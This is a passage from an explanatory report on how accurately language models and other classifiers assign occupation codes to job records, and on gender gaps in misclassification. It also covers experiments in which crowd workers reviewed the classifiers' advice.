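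The scores suggest that the workers often accepted two different codes for one job. FewSOC and Lightcast gave the same code for about 40% of the records. If each record had only one right code, at most one system could be right on the other 60%, so their scores could total at most $40 + 40 + 60 = 140$. Their actual scores, 72% and 65%, total 137. To reach that total with one right code per record, both systems would need to be right nearly every time they agreed, and one of them right nearly every time they disagreed, which is hard to believe for such short records. Each system's share of exactly right codes was therefore probably lower than its score.

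The workers also often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was 0.093. It rose to 0.21 among the more accurate workers and to 0.52 for clear-cut ratings of 1 or 4. Most of the disagreement was between 2 and 3, the ratings on either side of the line between wrong and correct. Achananuparp and colleagues conclude that judgments at the eight-digit level are very hard for non-experts.

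Still, the overall scores are similar across judges. Lightcast's codes score 63% when judged by GPT-4o, 63% by the first author and 65% by the crowd. FewSOC scores 72% with the crowd and 72% against the GPT-4o labels. This agreement is the best evidence that GPT-4o was a reasonable judge on average, but it isn't conclusive. Two judges can pass the same share of codes without passing the same ones, and the crowd's looser rule should have produced higher scores, all else being equal. The crowd also never rated the pipeline that scored 81%.

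### Newer models

In October 2025, Achananuparp and colleagues ran FewSOC on newer models, again with the GPT-4o labels as the standard:

| Model | Accuracy on Jobs12K |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (the original) | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 11 points lower than a much older GPT model. A platform that switches to the latest cheap model without testing it could lose accuracy and not notice.

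These results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform, since those are far more capable than any in the table. The researchers left out large reasoning models because they were too slow and expensive for coding records in bulk. Platforms face the same constraint (LinkedIn chose a small model for its job postings for this reason), so the cheap models are the relevant ones for now, though falling prices may soon change that. Reusing the labels to test newer models would also be a problem, because GPT-4o picked them from codes that earlier systems had proposed. A newer model that found a better code would presumably be marked wrong.

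### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Occupational health researchers have worked for decades on turning people's job descriptions into codes, which they use to estimate who was exposed to dust, solvents or other hazards. Their data isn't hiring data, but trained people have coded large amounts of it, so researchers can check software against human codes. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for existing tools. On records from the same source as the training data, the tools scored between 46% and 79% at the most detailed level of coding.

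The 79% is for a French list of industries. The top score for occupations is 74%. The three results for the US SOC at six digits are between 49% and 51%, far below the 81% on Jobs12K, which used even finer codes. The lower scores come mostly from older tools, and the records differ, so some of the gap may be real progress. But the gap probably also exists partly because human coders chose the correct codes for the lower-scoring tests, while a language model chose them for Jobs12K.

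The scores were much lower in an out-of-distribution test, where three tools scored 17% to 26%. AUTONOC, which had scored 65% on Canadian data, got about 20%. CASCOT, a tool from the University of Warwick, got 26%. *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2023) says earlier reports claimed that 80% of CASCOT's codes reach a confidence score of 40 and that 80% of those are correct, or 64% of all codes. It adds that the reports didn't give enough detail to verify the claim.

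All three results come from a single, unusually awkward dataset, AsiaLymph, so they don't show that every classifier loses two thirds of its accuracy on new data. AsiaLymph holds the job histories of people in a study of lymphoma in eastern Asia. They answered in Chinese, coders assigned codes from a national list, and the researchers then translated the answers into English and converted the codes to ISCO-88, an older version of the international list. In one record the job is "Farming" and the employer is "Going up to the mountains and down to the countryside", the name of a Mao-era campaign that sent young city people to work in villages. The three tools also used only the job title, while the human coders had the tasks, the employer and the employer's products as well.

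A fairer comparison uses a single dataset, AsiaLymph. The 2023 paper's classifier was trained on one part of it and tested on another. The 2026 paper's system, OPERAG, had no access to AsiaLymph's codes. It works much like the Singapore pipeline, but retrieves its candidate codes from the official ISCO-88 descriptions.

| Digits compared | Trained on AsiaLymph | OPERAG, not trained on it | CASCOT, not trained on it |
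|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 55.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 42.6% | 26.0% |

OPERAG is only 6 points behind the classifier trained on the same coders' work at the one-digit level, but 18 points behind at the four-digit level. This suggests that OPERAG usually identified roughly what kind of work a person did, and that much of the gap arose because it wasn't trained on how these particular coders drew fine distinctions. A platform that buys a classifier from elsewhere can expect a similar pattern, with the biggest losses at the detailed levels where recruiters filter.

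Some of OPERAG's errors happened before the language model made its final choice. The right code was missing from the 30 retrieved entries in 12% of cases, and from the final shortlist of five in 31%. The model was also compressed to run on an ordinary computer, because health data often can't leave the institution that holds it. A stronger model might do better. Langezaal and colleagues (2026) mention another language-model tool that reached 58% on 36,000 job advertisements, which are longer than survey answers and closer to what a hiring platform handles.

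### When experts disagree

Trained coders often disagree about the right code, and published estimates of how often they agree vary widely. Langezaal and colleagues (2026) give 44–89% in their abstract, 44–71% in their introduction and 42–71% in the next section. According to Langezaal and colleagues (2023), the 44–89% comes from a 2003 review and the 42–71% from four studies published between 2009 and 2019. For the 44–71% range, the 2026 paper cites only three of those four studies. It omits the German comparison by Massing and colleagues, which is presumably the source of the 42%. The 42–71% range is lower and more recent, and is the better guide.

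The German studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. With hundreds of codes to choose from, chance agreement is low, so kappa is close to the plain percentage. Massing and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.5 at four digits, with some systematic differences between agencies. Maaz, Trautwein and colleagues (2009), in *Intercoder-reliability for coding occupations according to ISCO-88*, had two professional institutions and two in-house coders code the jobs of 300 students' parents. The average kappa was 0.71 at one digit and 0.51 at four. So when two professionals code the same job in full detail, they choose the same code about half the time.

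AsiaLymph's human coders were typical. Different coding centres agreed on 51% to 56% of records at four digits, and Langezaal and colleagues (2026) say that OPERAG's 42.6% approaches this. The comparison flatters the software. The human figure is how often two centres matched each other, but OPERAG's is how often it matched the final code, which a third expert chose whenever the two centres disagreed. If the third expert always sided with one of them, the centres matched the final code on 76% to 78% of records on average. By that measure OPERAG is more than 30 points behind, not about 10. (The third expert may sometimes have chosen a different code altogether, which would bring the human figure down. The coders also had the original Chinese to work from.)

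The 2023 paper's title makes a stronger claim, that AI exceeds humans, which needs similar care. Its classifiers reached kappas of 0.57 to 0.78 at the fourth level, against 0.40 to 0.56 for human coders. But the human figures come from German surveys, while the classifiers worked on French, Dutch and Asian data. Each classifier was also trained and tested on codes from the same project, so it could learn how that project's coders assigned codes. Two agencies that code the same answers separately don't have that advantage. The result shows that software can imitate a given set of coders more closely than another agency would, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the software is better at identifying people's occupations.

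Accuracy in these tests therefore means agreement with particular coders and their conventions. AsiaLymph's coders put 7.1% of all records under "market gardeners and crop growers", a general code. OPERAG matched them on only 3.9% of those records and most often chose the more detailed code for field crop and vegetable growers, which a platform might well prefer. If OPERAG had followed the coders' convention on this one code, its overall accuracy would have been about 49% instead of 43%.

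Other mismatches come from missing information. OPERAG correctly coded only 2.3% of the directors and chief executives, because ISCO-88 separates them from general managers by company size, which the records rarely include. The human coders may have looked the companies up. Reading job titles more skillfully would not fix this, but using a search tool or asking the candidate might.

High agreement wouldn't prove that the codes were right either. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which is about sorting text into categories in general, warns that coders may agree because they all read the text too conservatively, and that a language model's choice is sometimes more appropriate than theirs.

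Disagreement between experts complicates the case for human review. To apply the break-even condition, someone has to classify each of a reviewer's changes as a fix or as damage. If a second expert would have chosen a different code half the time, the same reviewer can look careless or excellent depending on whose codes are the standard.

### Why wrong codes can still give right answers

More than half of OPERAG's occupation codes were wrong, yet the estimates of workers' exposure to hazards based on them were 90% to 99% accurate. The researchers looked up each code in a job-exposure matrix, a table that lists which hazards go with which occupations. The matrix they used most often covers 12 hazards, such as mineral dust, herbicides and metals. If the software confuses two kinds of office worker, both codes lead to "not exposed", so the error doesn't change the estimate.

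These accuracy figures are high partly because most people aren't exposed to most hazards. In the 2023 study, estimates of whether a person had been exposed to silica dust were 98.5% accurate. But only 2.6% of the jobs involved silica, so a program that always answered "not exposed" would have scored 97.4%. Among the jobs that did involve silica, the estimates were right 65.5% of the time. OPERAG did better on the 12 hazards in its test, but its accuracy among exposed workers still ranged from 73% to 98%. Those workers matter most in a health study, just as a candidate cares most whether the classifier finds the people in their own occupation.

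Coding errors matter little for some uses. The German agencies agreed on only about half of the detailed codes, but the social-status scores that Massing and colleagues derived from those codes had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.90. Neighbouring occupations tend to have similar status, so mistaking one for another barely changes the score. Maaz and colleagues likewise found that family background predicted outcomes equally well whichever coder's codes they used.

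In hiring, confusing two similar occupations would probably have little effect on a salary estimate, since data scientists and statisticians, for example, are paid roughly alike. But it would hide candidates from a recruiter's search unless the filter was broad enough to include both codes. Out of every 100 AsiaLymph records, OPERAG gave 43 the same four-digit code as the experts, 28 a different code in the same major group, and 29 a code in a different major group. If those records were candidates and the experts' codes were correct, a recruiter filtering by major group would miss 29 of them, and one filtering by exact code would miss 57.

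## Who is misclassified more often

An average accuracy figure doesn't show whose records the classifier gets wrong. If a search misses 57 candidates in 100, those candidates could be spread evenly across groups or come mostly from certain ones. Researchers have measured how errors differ by gender, largely with one dataset of online biographies. There are good reasons to expect more errors for migrants, veterans and career changers, but that expectation isn't based on measured error rates.

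### The biographies study

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether occupation classifiers make more mistakes about one gender than the other. Two of its authors worked at LinkedIn.

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English biographies that open with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, for a total of 397,340 biographies. Professors made up 30% of these, and rappers were the smallest group, with 1,406. The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns. They took the correct occupation from the opening sentence, then removed that sentence so that the classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest.

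They built three types of classifier. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, records only which words appear in the biography. The second averages the embeddings of those words. The third, a recurrent neural network, processes the words in order and learns which ones to weight most heavily.

For each occupation, they then compared the true positive rates:

$$\text{Gap} = \text{TPR}_{\text{women}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men}}$$

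A negative gap means the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men. For all three classifiers, the gap correlated strongly with the gender balance of the occupation (between 0.82 and 0.86). The classifiers tended to miss people more often in occupations with few people of their gender.

Surgeons are the clearest case. Women were the subjects of 14.6% of the surgeons' biographies in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. In a group of 1,000 surgeons with the same gender balance, it would correctly classify 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified.

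### Why a lower rate shrinks a group's share

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever an under-represented group has the lower true positive rate. Let $\pi$ be women's share of an occupation, and let $r_w$ and $r_m$ be the true positive rates for women and men.

1. The classifier finds a fraction $\pi r_w$ of everyone in the occupation who is a woman it gets right, and a fraction $(1-\pi) r_m$ who is a man it gets right.
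2. Together these make up the overall rate, $\bar r = \pi r_w + (1-\pi) r_m$.
3. Women's share of the people found is therefore $\pi r_w / \bar r$.
4. The overall rate $\bar r$ is a weighted average of $r_w$ and $r_m$, so it lies between them. If $r_w$ is the lower of the two, then $r_w / \bar r$ is less than 1, and women's share of the people found is smaller than $\pi$.

The proof applies to any group with the lower rate, including one that starts as the majority. The researchers focus on under-represented groups because in their case the classifier makes an existing imbalance worse. They argue that if past discrimination caused the imbalance, the classifier adds to that injustice.

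The theorem covers only people whom the classifier codes correctly. A recruiter who filters for surgeons also sees people whom the classifier has wrongly coded as surgeons. Women's share of the search results will be lower than 11.6% if they make up less than 11.6% of those wrongly coded people, and higher if they make up more.

### Swapping and deleting gender words

A gap could arise because the classifier uses gender itself or because women's and men's biographies differ in other ways. To separate the two, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gender words such as "she" and "he". A classifier that did not use gender would still predict the same occupation. They also trained classifiers on biographies without first names or the eleven most obvious gender words, which they call scrubbing.

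| Classifier | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation of gap with women's share, gender words kept | The same, gender words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

(The original biographies still had first names, so removing the names may account for some of the changes.)

The bag-of-words classifier assigned some women the right occupation only when the pronouns in their biographies were changed to male ones. With the original pronouns, it had coded 8.5% of the pastors in this group as teachers, and 4.8% of the surgeons as professors and 3.8% as physicians. Men were sometimes misclassified into a higher-status occupation. The most common error for male paralegals was attorney, and a search for paralegals would still miss them.

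The swap measures something narrower than the gap between real women and real men. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) separates the two measures for the same dataset and notes that, for one occupation, one measure can show a bias towards women while the other shows a bias towards men. A classifier might favour female pronouns in a given text and still miss more women than men because the women's biographies describe a different specialty.

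Deleting the gender words made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy about the same, but some gaps were still very large. The researchers also tested whether classifiers could still recognize gender, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. Two classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" gave them clues. The recurrent network also gave "women" more weight when trained without the gender words than when trained with them.

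A platform that deletes gender words from its training data also has to delete them from the résumés it classifies. When "she" appeared in a biography, the network trained without the word gave it more weight than the network trained with it. This was possible because the first network's embeddings already placed "she" close to other words it had trained on.

### What repeated use does

The imbalance can grow when people have to get past several classifiers in a row. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which only people who were correctly identified moved on to the next. Each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by $r_w / r_m$, the rate at which women are correctly identified divided by the rate for men. If the rates for surgeons stayed constant, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 9.2% after two and 4.4% after five. In the simulation itself,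 the gap between the two rates also widened as women's share fell, because the researchers had fitted the gap to the pattern across occupations.

The simulation illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. Surgeons whom a classifier misses are still surgeons, and new ones qualify every year. Women's share also keeps falling only if the classifier makes new mistakes in every round. If a platform stores one code per job and reuses it, the second search misses the same 66 women in every 146 as the first, and women's share of the surgeons found stays at 11.6%. The simulation fits better where a classifier's output decides who gets work or whose records train the next classifier.

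### From biographies to résumés

The surgeon figures probably overstate the problem for people with clear job titles. The researchers hid the sentence that named the occupation, but a platform usually has the job title. If a résumé says "surgeon", the classifier doesn't have to infer the occupation from a mention of a medical school. Hanna's title, "data specialist", is less clear, so her case is closer to the test.

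Résumés also contain fewer gendered words. They rarely have pronouns, though they do have a name at the top. The records in the Singapore study contain just a title and an employer, so they would reveal gender mainly through titles like "waitress". German and French have many more gendered titles. Gaps could still appear without gendered words if women and men in the same occupation tend to have different specialties, and so different titles.

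However, the biographies test had only 28 possible answers, while O*NET-SOC has 1,016. A longer list has more pairs of similar occupations to confuse, and this dataset can't show whether those confusions would differ by gender. People with online biographies also aren't typical workers, as the share of professors shows. No recruiter took part, so the study can show who would be left off a list of candidates but not who would miss out on a job.

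### Attempts at repair

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) tried to reduce the gap by training a classifier on equal numbers of women's and men's biographies. They used BERT, an older language model that developers adapt to a task by further training. Balancing the biographies made no difference, presumably because the words around the pronouns stayed the same. They then also deleted the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to "he" and "she", which reduced the gap in every occupation. However, some of the deleted words may also describe the work. An obstetrician's biography, for example, is likely to mention women because they are the patients.

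Baksi and colleagues found that the biographies used in this last stage of training mattered more than any bias BERT already had. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) is consistent with this finding. Language models that the researchers had made fairer at writing text still had an average gap of about 10 percentage points when classifying biographies. Deleting gender words reduced the gap to 6.6 points.

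Another method removes gender information from the numbers that represent a biography inside the model. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022), this reduced a summary measure of the gap from 16.7 to 13.5 but lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.5%. On a platform with a million profiles, that drop would mean about 27,000 more wrong codes, although errors overall would be distributed moderately more fairly.

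Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, got a better trade. During training, their classifier incurs a penalty when it is less confident about one gender than about the other in the same occupation. For surgeons, the penalty is proportional to

$$W^2 = \int_0^1 \left(F_w^{-1}(\tau) - F_m^{-1}(\tau)\right)^2 d\tau.$$

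Here $F_w^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the probabilities that the classifier gives to "surgeon" for female surgeons, and $F_m^{-1}(\tau)$ is the same quantile for male surgeons. The formula compares the median woman with the median man, the woman at the 90th percentile with the man at the 90th, and so on. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

They applied the penalty to surgeons and fashion models, the two occupations that had enough data and gaps of more than 10 points. For surgeons, neutralizing the gender words narrowed the gap a lot, and the penalty narrowed it more. For fashion models, neutralizing the words did little, but the penalty cut the gap almost in half. The penalty lowered accuracy slightly, but by less than neutralizing the words did.

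This method needs enough people of each gender in an occupation. Jourdan and colleagues left out some other occupations because the training data had too few, with fewer than 100 male paralegals and fewer than 100 female DJs. But people in a small gender minority within their occupation probably need the repair most.

### Do the gaps persist in newer language models?

First names affect which occupation a model predicts, at least in the small open models that researchers have tested recently. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models. The researchers took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each of 28 occupations, blanked out the names and pronouns, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn, which produced about 3.6 million prompts per model.

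The models more often recognized an occupation when the name fit the occupation's stereotype. In one biography of a dietitian who specializes in sports nutrition, Llama-3.1-8B answered "personal trainer" for Duc and Hunter but "dietitian" for Laquinta and Bonnie. Across all the names, its true positive rate for dietitians rose with how feminine the name was (a correlation of 0.68), and its rate for pastors fell (−0.55). These correlations measure the consistency of the pattern, not the size of the gaps. Only the name changed, so the name caused the difference. A platform could remove this particular effect by not sending the name to the classifier.

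Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, give sizes. They tested Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 on a smaller version of the dataset. Both models were more accurate for women overall, by 7 and 6 points. That might look like a bias against men, but overall accuracy depends partly on which occupations people have. A model can do well on occupations with many women and still miss female surgeons. To capture this, the researchers used the root mean square of the gaps across occupations:

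$$\text{RMS gap} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{28}\textstyle\sum_{y} \text{Gap}_y^2}$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) gender gap across occupations was 28.5 points for Llama-3.1 and 25.6 for Llama-3.2. Squaring the gaps keeps +20 points in one occupation from cancelling −20 in another, but it also gives big gaps more weight than small ones. Both RMS gaps are large, though chance inflates this measure when an occupation has few people of one gender.

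Telling Llama-3.2 in the prompt to be fair raised the RMS gap to 30.9. Lin and colleagues got much better results by finding the values near the model's output that were most associated with gender stereotypes and fixing them at a constant. One version of this reduced the RMS gap to 14.9 and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 77.3%. Another reduced the RMS gap to 10.5 but widened the difference in overall accuracy between women and men from 6 points to 9, so a platform would have to decide which of the two gaps mattered more.

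Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a related pattern in stories that a model wrote about workers. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to portray a worker as a woman, but the old differences between occupations remained. Their result shows how a model can portray women more often overall and still stereotype particular jobs, though they didn't test classification.

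Training a model on its own output can also widen the gap. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a very small model on biographies it had generated, then used it to classify real biographies into one of two similar occupations. When each generated biography began with the first words of a real one, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 80.1% to 81.9%, so a platform that tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. When the model was instead prompted with three examples and generated whole biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 and later fell back, while accuracy dropped to 71.7%.

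All of these models are small, like the ones platforms use for bulk coding. The best models of late 2026 may well have smaller gaps, if only because they make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show whether they do.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests 16 small open models on 30,000 of the biographies and reports accuracies from 13.9% to 74.6%. It also reports gender "gaps" of 13 to 29 points across the models. These gaps are easy to misread because they compare the occupations predicted for women with those predicted for men. Women and men in the dataset have different jobs, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap.

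### Misclassification is not the same as biased scoring

Much of the research on gender and hiring software is about scoring, where a model rates or recommends a candidate, and the results often differ from those for misclassification. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven of ten language models were biased against male candidates in at least one industry, and suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how the task is framed. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), which uses 332,044 Indian job ads, the most balanced model was Llama-3.1, which recommended a woman 41% of the time. Models also differ a lot. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), 29 comparisons between groups of names showed significant differences for Nemotron, and none did for three other models.

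*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) comes closest to separating the two problems. In the study, four language models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés that were identical except for the name. Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences about the person's experience, but it had more effect on the sentence that judged the person's fit for the job, mostly in a small number of extreme cases.

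A platform needs to test both its scores and its occupation codes for unequal treatment. A low score moves a candidate down the list, but a wrong code can keep the candidate off it, leaving no score to audit. An audit of scores could therefore find equal treatment of the women and men on the list even though the classifier has already dropped more of the women.

### People whose work fits the lists badly

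Gender is relatively easy to study because English biographies contain pronouns. The same problem could affect other groups, though the reasons to expect this come mostly from how classifiers work.

Ethnicity may affect who is misclassified. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-70B invented characters, it made 48% of the white ones software engineers and nearly all the Hispanic ones teachers or nurses. If similar associations affect classification, a Hispanic software engineer with a vague title would be more likely to get a wrong code. This inference is plausible, but inventing a character is a different task from classifying a résumé.

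Using a candidate's earlier jobs to code their current one improves accuracy on average but may lower it for people who have just changed occupation. Suppose a nurse retrains and becomes a "clinical data specialist". A classifier that uses only the current title and employer might code the new job correctly. One that also uses earlier jobs, as Revelio Labs does, may code it as nursing, because most people with ten years of nursing on their résumé are still nurses. Career changers probably also depend more than most candidates on being found for their new occupation.

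Migrants may have job titles with no close counterpart in the country where they are looking for work. A French *notaire* is a highly trained lawyer who handles property sales and inheritances, whereas an American notary public mainly witnesses signatures. A literal translation would give the lawyer a clerical code. The poor results on the translated AsiaLymph records are consistent with this concern, but those records were difficult to code for several other reasons, and the people in them weren't migrants.

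Veterans have a similar problem within one language. An American army medic may list the job as "68W", the army's code for it. The SOC has a separate major group for military occupations, and if the classifier puts the medic there, a hospital recruiter who filters for paramedics won't see someone with years of emergency experience. CareerBuilder's training data had far fewer military postings than engineering ones, so its classifier had fewer examples of such titles to learn from.

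New jobs have no fitting code because official lists take years to add them. When a job combines two occupations, a single code can describe only one of them. An "Office Manager / Bookkeeper" coded as an office manager doesn't appear in searches for bookkeepers, even though the code is partly right. The Jobs12K test left out such titles, so its 81% result doesn't show how often this happens.

A platform could measure these gaps in the same way as the gender gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues say their method would extend to other groups if their members can be identified. Work histories identify career changers and many veterans. Experts would need to code a sample from each group so that the platform could compare true positive rates within each occupation, for example between veterans and other people. Twenty veterans in one occupation would be too few to show much, but averaging the differences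 over many occupations could reveal that a classifier consistently misses veterans more often, say by 10 percentage points.

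## Experiments on people reviewing occupation and hiring recommendations

A platform that knows its classifier makes mistakes will probably ask people to check the codes. Whether that helps depends on how many wrong codes the reviewers fix and how many correct ones they replace with wrong ones. One experiment lets us estimate both numbers for occupation classification. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to pick out the members of an occupation from short biographies, with and without a classifier's advice. The workers did better with the advice than without it, but still much worse than the classifier alone.

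### Four biographies out of eight

The researchers rebuilt the dataset of online biographies from the 2019 study of gender gaps, again removing the sentence that names the person's occupation. They chose three pairs of occupations that their classifiers often confused: attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, and professor and teacher. Each participant saw eight biographies, four from each occupation in a pair, with equal numbers of women and men. Participants had to select the four people in one of the occupations, such as the surgeons. The researchers made 200 such sets for each of the six occupations, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed the task in August and September 2019.

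Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations that they knew came from an AI and could ignore. The recommendations came from a neural network, a simpler bag-of-words model, or a program that picked four biographies at random. The screen looked the same in each case and showed no reasons or confidence scores.

Half of the biographies in each set were right, so guessing would find 50% of them. The table gives the share that each group found:

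| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with its advice | Bag-of-words model alone | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 60% | 79% | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| Paralegal | 60% | 87% | 68% | 78% | 70% |
| Physician | 52% | 85% | 61% | 85% | 66% |
| Surgeon | 61% | 89% | 68% | 82% | 74% |
| Professor | 59% | 85% | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| Teacher | 53% | 86% | 61% | 87% | 74% |

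People alone found 52–61%, hardly better than guessing for physicians and teachers. The neural network found 79–89%, and people who saw its advice found 61–70%. Depending on the occupation, people with the advice did 6 to 11 percentage points better than people alone and 13 to 25 points worse than the network.

The advice would help a recruiter who sorts every biography by hand, but adding these reviewers to a platform that already assigns codes automatically would make the codes less accurate.

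### How the reviewers lost accuracy

Participants often over-relied on the models, which is the usual worry about human review. They accepted wrong advice from the neural network 50–66% of the time and from the bag-of-words model 70–81% of the time.

But participants also rejected a lot of correct advice, and this did more damage because most of the advice was correct. Peng and colleagues don't report how often it happened, but it follows from their other figures. Solved for $d$, the share of correct answers that reviewers spoil, the earlier formula for accuracy after review becomes

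$$d = 1 - \frac{a' - (1-a)c}{a}.$$

For surgeons with the neural network's advice, accuracy was $a = 0.89$ before review and $a' = 0.68$ after it. Participants accepted 64.5% of the wrong advice, so $c = 0.355$, and $d$ is about 0.28. In every 100 biographies, they corrected about 4 of the network's 11 errors but changed about 25 of its 89 correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy would have stayed the same if they had changed only about 4 correct answers.

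The same calculation for all six occupations gives these ranges:

| Source of the advice | Errors fixed ($c$) | Correct answers spoiled ($d$) | Highest $d$ that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 34–50% | 25–35% | 4–9% |
| Bag-of-words model | 19–30% | 14–26% | 3–8% |
| Random picks | 33–44% | 22–31% | 33–44% |

The neural network and the random program have nearly the same values of $c$ and $d$, so participants followed random advice about as readily as advice that was right 85% of the time. They had little way of telling the two apart, since they got no accuracy figure and no feedback. Random advice barely changed their accuracy, presumably because it pulled them towards right and wrong answers equally often.

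Participants followed the bag-of-words model more than the neural network, so they did better with it in every occupation, even though the neural network was slightly more accurate on average. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a word-based model easier to understand and therefore trust it more, but this is hard to reconcile with a screen that never showed how the model worked. The bag-of-words model may have made its errors on biographies that also mislead people, but people working alone agreed with the two models about equally often, so the difference remains unexplained.

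People working alone were wrong on 39–48% of the biographies, so participants would have made some of the errors they "accepted" even without the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticizes earlier research for overlooking this, and for studying over-reliance while neglecting other kinds of mistaken reliance. A platform that tracked only accepted errors would conclude that its reviewers were too trusting and might tell them to be more sceptical, even though these participants would have done better by accepting all the advice.

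A skilled reviewer would probably do better than the participants, who were crowd workers with no training in occupations. The instructions suggested they spend about a minute per biography. They also had to choose exactly four, so swapping a correct pick for a wrong one always produced two errors. On a platform, a reviewer can change one code without changing the others.

The models in these experiments are very old, and the case for human review gets weaker as classifiers improve. Language models may also be able to do the review. In *Beyond Procedure* (2026), a language model picks the occupation from a biography, using a prompt that tells it to act as an HR expert and gives it a shortlist of likely answers.

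### Gender gaps after review

Peng and colleagues also compared the true positive rates for women and men. In the table below, a positive number means that women in the occupation were correctly identified more often than men, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap. Attorneys and professors had no significant gaps under any condition.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with its advice | Bag-of-words model alone | People with its advice |
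|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
| Physician | −2 | +9* | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

(The paper's text describes the neural network as free of significant bias, but its published results show significant gaps for three occupations.)

Participants showed no significant gender gaps with the neural network's advice. With the bag-of-words model's advice, they missed female surgeons 16 percentage points more often than male surgeons, the same gap as the model's own. These results seem to favor the neural network and to show that human review can reduce a classifier's gender gaps.

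This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random advice shrank the gaps too, to 7 points for paralegals and 3 for teachers, neither significant. Random advice also produced a significant 13-point gap against female surgeons, although neither people alone nor the random program had a significant gap for surgeons. Chance may well explain some of these changes.

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment by the same group on the next step, in which someone chooses from a list of candidates whose occupation is already known. More than 4,900 participants each saw eight fictional candidates with comparable qualifications and, without AI advice, ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned the candidates' genders at random and varied the share of women on the list.

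When half the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender bias in 10 of the 14 occupations, including plumbers and orthopedic surgeons, very few of whom are women. But participants favored women as nannies and as obstetrician-gynecologists. Sixteen of 100 participants picked four female obstetrician-gynecologists; by chance, only one or two would have. Changing the share of women on the list didn't remove this preference. The bias appeared across the four picks as a group but not in the first pick, perhaps because people fall back on stereotypes after they have picked the best candidate.

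The result for the ten occupations is encouraging if recruiters behave like crowd workers, but it doesn't help candidates whom the classifier has hidden. Even a perfectly fair recruiter passes on any change the classifier made to women's share of the list.

### Explaining the recommendation

Peng and colleagues gave reviewers recommendations without reasons. A platform could also show the reasons, most simply by highlighting the words that influenced the classifier, so that the reviewer can reject a code based on bad reasons.

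In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) ran an experiment on occupation classification. They recruited 600 people without special expertise to read 14 biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. The AI's recommendation was right for eight of the biographies. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

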